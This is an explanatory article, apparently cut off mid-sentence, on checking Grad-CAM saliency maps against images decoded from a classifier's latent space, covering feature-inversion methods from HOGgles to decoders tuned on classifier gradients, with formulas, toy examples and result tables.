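# Perception visualization: checking saliency maps against images decoded from a network's latent space

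## What a saliency map shows and what it leaves out

Perception visualization is a technique for explaining the output of an image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. It pairs a saliency map, which marks the parts of the picture that mattered to the output, with an image that a second network generates from the classifier's internal numbers. Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi introduced the pairing in *Perception Visualization* (2022) because a saliency map alone shows where the evidence for a category is but not what it is. Several related methods have the same aim. Some search for a picture whose internal numbers match a given set, and some gradually alter a picture while recording the classifier's score.

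### From pixels to class scores

A classifier receives a digital photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. It passes them through a sequence of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images until recently, most layers slide small blocks of weights, called filters, across the grid. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the results. In most layers it then replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). Applying one filter across the whole grid produces one grid of responses, called a feature map or channel. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many labelled pictures until the network's final scores agree with the labels as often as possible.

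Much of the work on explaining classifiers uses ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research described in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer produces 64 channels on a grid of 112 by 112 cells. Later stages shrink the grid to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 cells a side, while the number of channels rises from 256 to 2,048. The last convolutional output is therefore a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, or 100,352 in all. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, although its values depend on a wider area of the picture.

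In its last few steps, the network averages each channel over the 49 cells, which leaves 2,048 numbers and discards information about position. A final layer computes one weighted sum of those numbers for each of 1,000 categories, and a function called softmax converts the sums into positive values that add up to one. The categories come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. He and colleagues used 1.28 million of them for training.

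A picture's latent representation at an internal layer is the set of numbers the network computes for it there. The latent space is the space of all such representations. For ResNet-50's last convolutional output, it has 100,352 dimensions.

### How Grad-CAM computes a map

A saliency map scores how much each region of an image mattered to a network's prediction. Software usually displays it as a heat map, a colour overlay on the photograph, and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists heat maps as the most common way of presenting regional importance. The oldest method for deep networks is also the easiest to follow. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes how Zeiler and Fergus covered one small patch of a photograph at a time with a grey square and recorded how far the network's score for a class fell. The score for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's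 face. The method needs hundreds of runs of the network per picture, and the choice of a grey square is arbitrary.

Faster methods use gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every number at once. *CE-FAM* (2025) sorts saliency methods by whether they work back from the score to the pixels, weight the feature maps of a late layer, or perturb the input. Grad-CAM, the method that Giulivi and colleagues adopted, weights feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, define it in two steps:

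$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k},\qquad L_{ij}^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for category $c$ before softmax, $A_{ij}^k$ is the value of channel $k$ in the cell at row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The first step averages the gradients over each channel to get its weight. The second adds up the weighted channels and applies a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the evidence in favour of the category. When they removed the ReLU, the error in locating objects on ImageNet rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent. The resulting map has only one value for each cell of the layer, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

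A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take a 2 by 2 grid with two channels, and suppose that channel 1 responds to fur and channel 2 to woven texture:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the category "cat", let the gradient be 2 in every cell of channel 1 and −1 in every cell of channel 2, so the averages, which are the channel weights, are also 2 and −1. The top-left cell of the map is 2 × 6 − 1 × 6 = 6, and the same sum in the other cells gives 2, 0 and 2. For "laundry basket", let the weights be −1 for fur and 2 for weave. The top-left cell is again 6, from −6 + 12. The bottom-right cell is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

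$$L^{\text{cat}}=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^{\text{basket}}=\begin{pmatrix}6&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two maps agree in three cells out of four, including the brightest, although one category gains from fur and the other from weave.

The toy gradients are constant within a channel because the gradients at the end of ResNet-50 are too. Its head averages each channel over the grid and then takes a weighted sum, so every cell of channel $k$ has the same gradient, the final layer's weight $w_k^c$ divided by $Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that for networks of this shape Grad-CAM reduces, up to a constant factor, to an older method called class activation mapping. This structure also means that the cells of the map, before the ReLU, add up to the category's score (apart from any fixed offset in the last layer). In the toy case "cat" scores 10 and "laundry basket" scores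 7. If those were the only two categories, softmax would give "cat" about 95 per cent, even though a user could hardly tell the two maps apart.

### The cat and the laundry basket

Giulivi and colleagues open with a real example, a photograph that a classifier labels "cat". The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "laundry basket" are essentially the same, so a user can't tell from them why the classifier chose "cat".

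This appears to conflict with a central claim of the Grad-CAM paper, that the maps are class-discriminative, meaning they differ by category. The paper demonstrates this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, where the map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" only the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues also showed 43 online workers explanations for images containing two kinds of object. The workers identified the category being explained in 61.23 per cent of cases with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM, against 44.44 per cent with an earlier gradient method. The two findings are compatible because Grad-CAM can separate two categories only when the evidence for them lies in different places, as it does for two animals side by side.

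*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two saliency maps for a photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the two look alike. Rudin attributes this to the tendency of saliency maps to highlight edges whatever the category. She warns that a paper hides the problem if it prints only the map for the correct label, because readers see a sensible region highlighted and don't learn that the wrong labels would have highlighted it too.

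The formula loses the "what" when it sums over channels. The brightest toy cell holds a 6 for both categories, which doesn't show whether it came from 12 − 6 or from −6 + 12. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes saliency maps in general as many internal processes superimposed in one picture. In one of its examples, the map for a bird, a northern flicker, highlights the head, in particular a black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered to the decision. In another, a network estimates people's ages. The map marks the eye region in three faces of different ages, while a finer analysis attributes the estimates to large irides in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult and heavy wrinkles in the oldest face.

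What a saliency map leaves out matters most when the user wants to know why the classifier was wrong. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ResNet-50 that labels a photograph of a man on the moon "shovel". The saliency map does not explain the mistake. The paper's method breaks the latent representation into recurring components, and it points to "dirt" and to something like ski trousers, which people often wear in pictures of snow shovelling. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) hypothesizes more generally that saliency methods fail in various settings because they leave people to guess, possibly wrongly, which features the model responded to.

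Sometimes it is easy to guess from a saliency map what a network has learned. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on results from an image search engine, and Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The suspicion held up. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women, and after the researchers balanced the set, accuracy on new pictures rose from 82 to 90 per cent. The map only highlighted regions, which people interpreted as signs of gender and could then check against the counts and the retrained model.

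So far this section has assumed that a saliency map marks the right location, which may not hold. As Bau notes, Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification; people use it because it works well in practice. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254, which is weak, though higher than the 0.168 for the earlier gradient method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some other saliency methods give results that do not depend on the model at all. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) treats a map as a causal claim and tests it by deletion. A map passes if removing the region it highlights changes the score more than removing a region chosen without using the network. Of seventeen maps tested on a detector of AI-generated photographs, twelve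 beat a random map on locally edited pictures and eight on fully generated ones, but no variant of Grad-CAM showed an advantage on either. The result does not carry over directly to a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, because traces of image generation, unlike objects, spread over the whole frame. Still, it means that a user should test whether the map marks the right location before asking what is there.

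### Encoders, decoders and two kinds of latent space

One way to recover the missing "what" is to go back to the numbers before Grad-CAM adds them up, and to turn them into a picture. This requires cutting the classifier in two. Fel and colleagues write a classifier as a first part, which computes the latent representation, followed by a second part, the head, which computes the scores from it. The first part is an encoder $E$, since it turns an image $x$ into a latent representation $z=E(x)$. A decoder $D$ is a network that someone trains to turn $z$ back into an image, and the image it produces is the reconstruction:

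$$y=D(E(x))$$

An autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but they are trained together to reproduce the input, so training pushes its encoder to keep whatever the decoder needs. A classifier's encoder is trained on labels and stays fixed while the decoder learns. Its training rewarded keeping details such as the colour of a wall or the number of a cat's whiskers only if they helped with the label. A detail missing from the reconstruction may therefore be one that the classifier discarded.

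The literature also uses "latent space" in a second sense, often without distinguishing it from the first. A generative model is a network trained to produce realistic pictures from lists of numbers, and those lists make up its latent space. The classifier under study never computes these lists, and its head cannot take them as input. To score a point in the generative model's space, one must therefore generate the picture and run the whole classifier on its pixels.

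An image decoded from the classifier's own features is evidence about what those features contain, because the classifier computed them. An image from a separate generative model is evidence about the classifier only through the score the classifier gives it. If the pictures gain whiskers as a researcher moves through the generative model's latent space, that shows something about the generative model. If the "cat" score rises at the same time, the classifier may be responding to the whiskers or to something else that changed along with them.

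### Two questions about any decoded image

Suppose that a decoder, working from the features behind the "cat" label, draws a furry shape with two pointed ears. A decoder learns from thousands of photographs which things usually appear together, so it could draw ears because the 100,352 numbers encode them, or because the numbers encode fur and the furry things in its training set mostly had ears. Blur is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have discarded the detail or the decoder may not have learned to render it. Giulivi and colleagues themselves observe that a decoder trained only to match pixels might learn to restore the input from any representation, whether or not the classifier's prediction was correct. Such a decoder would hide the errors that a user was looking for.

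Even a perfect decoder would not reveal whether the classifier uses what the decoded image shows. A feature of the image is retained if it can be recovered from the latent representation, and used if changing it alone changes the classifier's output. ResNet-50, for example, retains spatial layout up to its last convolutional layer, but its head does not use it. The head averages over the 49 cells of the last grid, so exchanging any two cells leaves all 1,000 scores unchanged. In the toy case, the scores stay at 10 and 7 however the four cells are shuffled, as long as both channels move together. A decoder receives the grid with its layout intact, so it can use the layout to draw the cat on the left or the right.

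Something similar holds after the averaging. The final layer maps 2,048 numbers to 1,000 scores, so the averaged features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any score. Experiments would have to measure how much of the visible content of real photographs lies along those directions, but work on individual features gives some reason to expect that the amount is not negligible. Achtibat and colleagues find that a feature strongly activated by a picture is not always useful to the model's prediction, and Fel and colleagues caution that a model may not classify by the concepts that make sense to people. If a decoder faithfully drew both fur and wicker from the features of the cat photograph, information about both would have reached the last convolutional layer. Finding out which of them produced the label "cat" would still require changing one while holding the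 other fixed.

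## 2013 to 2016: recovering an image from a network's features

The idea of turning features back into a picture predates the networks described so far. Researchers inverted small neural networks in the late 1980s, and by 2011 others had rebuilt photographs from the descriptors that software uses to match images. Around 2013, researchers made an early attempt to explain recognition errors this way, for object detectors that used hand-designed features.

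### A car in the water

A detector of that kind slides a window across a photograph and computes a fixed description of each patch, often a histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG. HOG divides the patch into small cells and records how strongly brightness changes in each of several directions within each cell. It discards absolute brightness and the exact position of edges. A linear classifier then scores the description for categories such as "car" or "person". In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (2012), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues asked why such a detector had reported a car in a patch of open water. Their method became known as HOGgles, after the title of the 2013 conference version.

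HOGgles learns two dictionaries of about a thousand entries each from about a million patches. Each entry in the first dictionary, $U$, is a small image, and the matching entry in the second, $V$, is a piece of HOG description. A patch $x$ and its description $h$ share one list of coefficients $a$:

$$x=Ua,\qquad h=Va$$

To invert a description, the software looks for a few entries whose combination $Va$ is close to $h$, then combines the corresponding images into $Ua$. This takes less than two seconds on an ordinary processor.

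Inverting the water's features produced an image that looks like a car. The detector's other high-scoring false alarms for cars, chairs and people also looked like those objects when inverted. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors, and that a better learning algorithm or more training data would probably not remove them.

They also tested whether people could recognize what the inverted images showed. They took 2,000 windows from PASCAL VOC 2011, a set of photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object, and showed each inversion to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers picked the right category for 38.3 per cent of the HOGgles images, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing. With the usual diagram of HOG, a grid of strokes showing edge directions, their accuracy was 19.1 per cent, and that of doctoral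 students in computer vision was only 23.3 per cent. Closeness to the original pixels does not reliably predict how well people recognize an image. A simpler inversion, which averages the patches that a detector trained on the HOG description scores highest, had a higher pixel correlation with the originals than HOGgles (0.671 against 0.637), but workers recognized only 28.2 per cent of its images.

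In a second study, workers took the place of the detector's classifier and judged about 5,000 windows per category from the inversions alone. They did as well as the detector on cars, slightly better on chairs and slightly worse on people. When they saw the original photographs, they identified chairs almost perfectly. Vondrick and colleagues take this gap between photographs and inversions as a measure of what HOG discards. Some of the gap may come from the inversion, though, since the workers never saw the HOG numbers themselves.

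Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) found some evidence for that suspicion in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They ran HOGgles images back through HOG and measured how far the results were from the original descriptions. The match was loose, with an average error of 66 per cent of the distance between the descriptions of two different photographs. A car-shaped inversion is therefore only moderate evidence that the water and a real car have similar HOG descriptions, although the detector's high score shows that they agree on the features it weights heavily.

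### Searching for an image with the right features

Mahendran and Vedaldi's own method treats the pixels as unknowns and adjusts them until the encoder computes the desired features, so it needs no dictionary. For HOG, this cut the error to 28 per cent but took 60 seconds per image, against two or three for HOGgles. The method needs only gradients from the encoder, so they could also apply it to a convolutional network.

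Let $z_0=E(x_0)$ be the latent representation of the original photograph. Apart from a scaling constant, the search minimizes

$$\frac{\lVert E(x)-z_0\rVert^2}{\lVert z_0\rVert^2}+\lambda_1\sum_i |x_i|^6+\lambda_2\sum_{i,j}\Big((x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big)^{\beta/2}$$

The first term measures the mismatch between representations. The other two are regularizers, penalties that keep the image natural-looking. One grows steeply when pixel values leave their normal range. The other, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Its exponent $\beta$ determines how heavily it penalizes gradual changes relative to sharp ones. With $\beta=1$, a jump from 0 to 1 in a single step adds a penalty of 1, and so does a climb in four steps of 0.25. With $\beta=2$, the jump still adds 1, but the climb adds only 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated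 bright spikes in their images with $\beta=1$. Using $\beta=2$ removed the spikes and softened the edges.

The search starts from random noise and uses no information about the original photograph except $z_0$. At each step, the software runs the encoder on the current image, computes the gradient of the whole expression with respect to every pixel, and adjusts the pixels slightly to reduce the expression's value. The network's weights stay fixed. In a longer version of the work, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) use 300 such steps, randomly shifting the image by a few pixels each time to get crisper results, and then 50 more without the shifts.

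They applied the method to every layer of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which each output depends on every input. The last convolutional stage, CONV5, outputs 9,216 numbers after pooling. The fully connected layers FC6 and FC7 output 4,096 each, and FC8 outputs 1,000, one score per category.

The first few layers were almost perfectly invertible. Reconstructions from the later convolutional layers still looked like the photograph but grew fuzzier with depth. From FC6 onwards, the search returned a composition of parts similar but not identical to the original's. A flamingo reconstructed from the deepest layers became several flamingos, or pieces of flamingo, at different positions and sizes. An abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet category also left recognizable traces in every layer. When Mahendran and Vedaldi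 inverted that pattern from VGG-VD, a deeper network, the texture survived, but the corners, edges and coloured patches were in different places in each reconstruction.

Such differences between runs are informative because each run starts from different noise. If two reconstructions match the representation equally well but differ in the position of a leg, the representation does not fix that position. To check that the mismatches weren't caused by failed searches, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 searches for each of 24 photographs. The errors varied little from run to run except under the strongest regularization. They also fed the reconstructions back into AlexNet, which in most settings gave more than 80 per cent of them the same label as the original.

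The regularizers contribute a good deal to the images' natural look. Cutting the total-variation penalty for FC8 to a hundredth of its usual weight reduced the error at that layer from 8.5 to 5.3 per cent of the distance between two photographs' features. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that considerably weaker penalties give images that match the photograph's features accurately but barely resemble a natural image. In a study, 13 people chose which of two reconstructions was easier to understand, and for the deepest layers they favoured strong regularization. The recognizable picture is therefore one of a much larger set of images with nearly the same features, chosen because people can interpret it.

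### A trained decoder and its averages

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a decoder. They trained it on ImageNet photographs and AlexNet's representations of them. The decoder reverses the usual order of a convolutional network, with layers that double the size of the grid until it reaches image size. Training minimizes the squared difference between the pixels of the photograph and those of the reconstruction, averaged over all photographs:

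$$\min_D\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-D(z)\rVert^2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(z)=\mathbb{E}[x\mid z]$$

The expression on the right is the average of all natural images that have the representation $z$, weighted by how common they are. A single pixel is enough to see why. Suppose that two images are equally likely and share the same representation, but a certain pixel is black (0) in one and white (1) in the other. The decoder receives the same $z$ in both cases, so it has to give one answer $g$ for both. Its expected squared error is

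$$\tfrac12(g-0)^2+\tfrac12(g-1)^2=\left(g-\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac14$$

The error is smallest at $g=0.5$, where it is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a guess of black or white. The best guess is therefore grey, even though it is wrong in either case. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (2015) makes the same point about predicted video frames, where the average minimizes squared error even if that value almost never occurs. Across a whole picture, this averaging causes blur. If the representation doesn't determine whether a whisker is slightly higher or lower, the decoder draws a faint smear over both positions.

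Dosovitskiy and Brox interpret the amount of this blur as the degree to which a layer ignores variation in its input. A region is sharp when the representation, together with what the decoder has learned about natural images, determines how it looks. That learned knowledge can supply details that the representation lacks. The two also trained decoders on HOG and two other hand-designed descriptions computed from greyscale copies of the photographs, which contain no colour. The decoders still coloured sky, sea, grass and trees, often correctly, though people sometimes stayed grey and the colours were occasionally wrong. Green grass in a reconstruction may therefore reflect only the colour of grass in the training photographs.

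AlexNet receives colour, and its deep layers retain more of it than the search had recovered. Dosovitskiy and Brox could recover the colours and rough positions of large objects even from FC8, although the pixel error roughly doubled between CONV5 and FC6. Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the upper layers are sharper but have the wrong colours and positions. Since both methods used nearly the same network, the correct colours and positions must have been present in the features. The search probably misses them because it measures only the total distance, to which many small numbers contribute little. A reconstruction found by search can therefore lack something that is still in the representation.

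Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to green and to blue, then decoded the FC8 scores of each version. The decoded images kept the colours. Dosovitskiy and Brox also decoded the scores with the five highest set to zero, and then with all the others set to zero. Most of the information about the picture lay in the 995 lower scores. The label depends only on which score is highest, so most of what the decoder drew came from scores that did not decide the label. In the previous section's terms, the decoder was showing retained features, and the experiment gives a reason to doubt that many of them were used.

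Some blur could also come from the decoder's limits. For comparison, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders of the same design, updating AlexNet's weights as well as the decoder's. These autoencoders reproduced the input almost perfectly from CONV5, so the researchers attribute the difference to AlexNet's training on labels.

How much of an image can be recovered depends on the network. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) applies trained decoders to vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Among encoders with the same architecture, those with a finer grid of features retained more visual information, and those with image-based training objectives preserved more structural detail. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) works backwards through the classifier's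 own layers, with small trained corrections between them. On 185 pet photographs, its reconstructions from a vision transformer had a correlation of only 0.217 with the input, compared with 0.009 when the corrections were untrained, though object outlines became visible when the contrast was raised.

### Sharpness and invented detail

Pixel error penalizes a sharp picture for small misplacements. Take a zebra's stripes, coded 0 and 1. If a decoder draws them perfectly but one stripe's width too far left, every pixel is wrong by 1, while a plain grey rectangle is wrong by only 0.5. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, use this example to argue for a different loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction $y=D(E(x))$, it has three terms:

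$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_{\text{feat}}\lVert C(y)-C(x)\rVert^2-\lambda_{\text{adv}}\log P(y)+\lambda_{\text{img}}\lVert y-x\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the two images in the feature space of a network $C$. The convolutional layers of AlexNet worked best as $C$. Their features respond strongly to edges and textures but only weakly to small shifts. The second term is adversarial. A discriminator network trains alongside the decoder to tell reconstructions from real photographs, and $P(y)$ is the probability it gives to $y$ being real. The decoder lowers its loss by producing images with a high $P(y)$. The third term is the earlier pixel error, which keeps training stable.

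Removing the loss terms one at a time shows what each contributes. Pixel error alone gives blurry images. Without the adversarial term, the images are full of noise, because many unnatural images have nearly the same features as the photograph. Without the feature term, the reconstructions are sharp but show different objects from the photograph, because any realistic picture that roughly fits the blurred average satisfies the adversarial and pixel terms.

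The errors for AlexNet show the trade-off. In each cell of the table, the first number is the distance between the pixel values of the photograph and its reconstruction, and the second is the distance between their features. Both are percentages of the average distance between two different photographs, so a randomly chosen photograph would score about 100.

| Method | CONV5 | FC6 | FC7 | FC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
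| Search by gradient descent | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| 2015 decoder, pixel error only | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| 2016 decoder, pixel error only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| 2016 decoder, all three terms | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

The feature error of 79 in the third row means that AlexNet's features for the blurred reconstruction are almost as far from the original's as those of an unrelated photograph. This can happen because the average of many images that share a representation need not have that representation itself. With all three terms, the feature error drops to 48, but the pixel error rises from 46 to 55.

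Later evidence supports the feature term as a measure of likeness. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) compares several measures with a large set of human similarity judgements, and distances between deep features match those judgements far better than the standard pixel-based measures do. Giulivi and colleagues also used more than pixel error to train the decoder in Perception Visualization.

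The adversarial term has a drawback for explaining a classifier, though. In the black-or-white example, grey reflects the uncertainty, but a discriminator that has seen only black or white pixels there will reject it. The decoder does better to pick one, say black, whichever the photograph contained. The result looks as certain as a pixel that the features do determine. Readers can take blur in the 2015 reconstructions as a sign of uncertainty, but the sharper images of 2016 largely remove that sign.

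One remedy is to show several images for the same features. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) extended HOGgles to do this by penalizing each new inversion for resembling the earlier ones. Getting varied images from the trained decoder was harder. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that feeding in random noise along with the features doesn't help, because the training set has just one photograph per representation and nothing in the loss rewards variety. Later models could sample many images, including the one in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018).

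### Search or decoder for a single mistake

In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) place the two methods in one family and note that a decoder must be trained for each representation but is then several orders of magnitude faster. Dosovitskiy and Brox give about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, against 6 seconds for the search. They trained a separate decoder for each layer, with between 15 and 60 passes through the ImageNet training set. The search is quicker for a single photograph because it avoids this training, but the decoder's speed soon makes up for the training time when processing a whole test set or running an interactive tool.

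Suppose that a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "laundry basket". The search's only built-in preference is for smooth images in a normal brightness range, so if something like wicker appears in the reconstruction, it most likely came from the features. But the search may leave out properties that the features retain, as it did with colour. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers also have parts scattered across the frame, so a user can't overlay one on a saliency map to see what was in the bright region. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers, where Grad-CAM usually operates, keep the layout well enough for that.

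The trained decoder preserves positions better at every depth, which makes its images easier to compare with a saliency map. Its drawback is that the images also depend on the training set. Hardly any two photographs have exactly the same representation, so in practice the decoder generalizes from training photographs with similar ones. If the cat's features are close to those of baskets, the decoder may draw wicker. This would expose a real confusion in the features, as with the car in the water, but the details of the weave would come from baskets in the training photographs.

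A user can check the reconstruction by running the classifier on it. If the label is again "laundry basket", the reconstruction contains something sufficient to cause the mistake, though it may not be what caused it in the photograph. If the label changes, the reconstruction has lost or altered something that mattered and can't be used to explain the original error. This is a serious risk with a decoder trained only on pixels, because the features of its blurred averages are far from those of the photograph.

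## 2018 to 2020: autoencoders tied to a classifier, and the reference they need

A researcher can run the classifier on a finished reconstruction, and can also train the decoder to produce pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Palacio, Folz and colleagues did the latter in *What do Deep Networks Like to See?* (2018), using an autoencoder placed in front of a trained classifier. They expected the autoencoder to learn to keep the parts of a photograph that the classifier uses and drop the rest.

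### Tuning a decoder on a classifier's gradients

Their autoencoder was SegNet, a network originally designed for outlining objects in photographs. Its encoder is a version of VGG-16, a sixteen-layer classifier, and its decoder has the same layers in reverse order. Palacio and colleagues first trained it on pixel error with about 92 million photographs from Flickr, using each one only once. They then fed its output to a classifier with fixed weights, computed the error of the classifier's prediction, and sent the gradient of that error back through the classifier into the autoencoder. Updating only the decoder gave the best results. With $E_S$ for SegNet's encoder, $C$ for the classifier, $t$ for the correct label and $\ell$ for the classification error, this second stage minimizes

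$$\min_D\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(C(D(E_S(x))),\,t\big)$$

The decoder never receives the classifier's latent representation. It works from SegNet's, and the classifier influences the picture only through the gradients during training.

SegNet also passes much more information to its decoder than the size of its smallest grid suggests. The encoder shrinks the grid by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each block of two by two cells. Along with the final grid, the decoder receives an index for every block, recording which of the four cells held that number. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the first pooling stage produces 64 × 128 × 128 indices of two bits each, about 2.1 million bits, while the uncompressed photograph has about 1.6 million. Because these indices bypass the final grid, SegNet can return pixel-accurate pictures even though that grid is one thirty-second as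 wide as the input. Sharp detail in its output therefore doesn't show that a compact description held that detail, let alone that the classifier's description did.

ResNet-50 correctly labels 74.02 per cent of ImageNet's validation photographs. Its accuracy drops to 71.19 per cent on the generic autoencoder's reconstructions and rises to 74.94 per cent once the autoencoder is tuned for ResNet-50. AlexNet, VGG-16 and LeNet-5, a small early network, also score higher on their tuned reconstructions than on the originals, while Inception v3 scores 0.41 points lower. Palacio and colleagues then tested each classifier on the reconstructions tuned for the others. The table, which omits LeNet-5, gives the percentage labelled correctly.

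| Pictures | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 54.96 | 71.35 | 74.02 | 77.12 |
| Generic autoencoder | 51.89 | 67.59 | 71.19 | 74.42 |
| Tuned for AlexNet | 56.13 | 0.97 | 9.25 | 53.75 |
| Tuned for VGG-16 | 53.62 | 71.63 | 73.00 | 74.00 |
| Tuned for ResNet-50 | 49.72 | 7.10 | 74.94 | 72.49 |
| Tuned for Inception v3 | 30.24 | 45.55 | 45.40 | 76.71 |

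Palacio and colleagues explain the differences by how much of a photograph each classifier uses. VGG-16 would use the most, because pictures tuned for it suit the other networks nearly as well as the originals do. AlexNet would use so little that pictures tuned for it lose nearly everything VGG-16 needs. They conclude that a network like ResNet-50 may use a tenth of the input or less. But that tenth is a ratio of accuracies, not a share of the photograph. VGG-16 scores 7.10 per cent on pictures tuned for ResNet-50, which is about a tenth of its usual score.

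### Perception or a helpful added signal

The tuned decoder may also be adding artifacts to the pictures. Palacio and colleagues report a checkerboard pattern across the whole frame in the pictures tuned for AlexNet and ResNet-50, and a pink hue in AlexNet's. VGG-16 fails on both sets, although its accuracy also drops to 4.16 per cent on pictures tuned for LeNet-5, and the paper doesn't describe how those look. Two unrelated photographs also come out relatively similar after tuning for AlexNet or ResNet-50, as one would expect if the decoder added the same pattern to both. Inception v3 still recognizes more than half of AlexNet's pictures, so the objects can't have disappeared from them. VGG-16 may be failing because the pattern disturbs it, but one can't tell from the accuracies whether the pattern or missing information is the cause. Testing VGG-16 again with the checkerboard filtered out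 would help to decide.

The same doubt applies to the gain over the originals. Tuning may have removed distractions, as Palacio and colleagues believe. Tuned reconstructions also withstand added noise better than the originals, for every classifier and at every noise level. But the autoencoder is a large network that learns from labels in the second stage, so it could do part of the recognizing and strengthen whatever raises the correct class's score.

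*Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with a privacy method meant to produce pictures that one chosen classifier can label and others can't. It compresses each picture into 512 numbers and trains both encoder and decoder without any pixel error, using only the chosen classifier's error and a penalty that encourages compression. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the chosen classifier still labels up to 72.23 per cent correctly, while the accuracy of all the others falls below 2 per cent, close to the 1 per cent expected from guessing. The encoder is built on ResNet-18, which can learn to recognize the objects itself, so it could pass on little more than the category, and the decoder could draw a pattern that the chosen classifier associates with that category. Such a picture would show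 how to produce a label, which may have little to do with how the classifier reaches that label from a photograph. Palacio and colleagues started from a pixel-accurate autoencoder and changed only its decoder, so their pictures are much less extreme, but the classifier's accuracy on them is not evidence of perception either.

An autoencoder in front of the classifier also affects gradient-based saliency maps. *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018) uses the same kind of tuned autoencoder to protect a ResNet-50 against manipulated inputs. The gradients of the classifier alone differ considerably from those of every combination of autoencoder and classifier, and gradients that pass through an autoencoder depend little on the chosen label. A saliency map computed from them would be a poor guide to the classifier itself.

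The tuned pictures do little to explain a single mistake, such as the cat labelled "laundry basket". Palacio and colleagues note that the patterns do not depend on the image's content, so they describe the classifier's general tendencies and can't show what it identified a particular region as.

### A mask in place of a decoder

A method that may only copy from the photograph can't paint in patterns of its own. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, first tried an ordinary inversion and subtracted the result from the photograph, but neighbouring pixels of the same colour got very different scores. They then restricted the inverted image to a mixture of the photograph $x$ and a blurred copy $p$:

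$$\Phi(m)=x\odot m+p\odot(1-m),\qquad m=\sum_k\omega_k A^k$$

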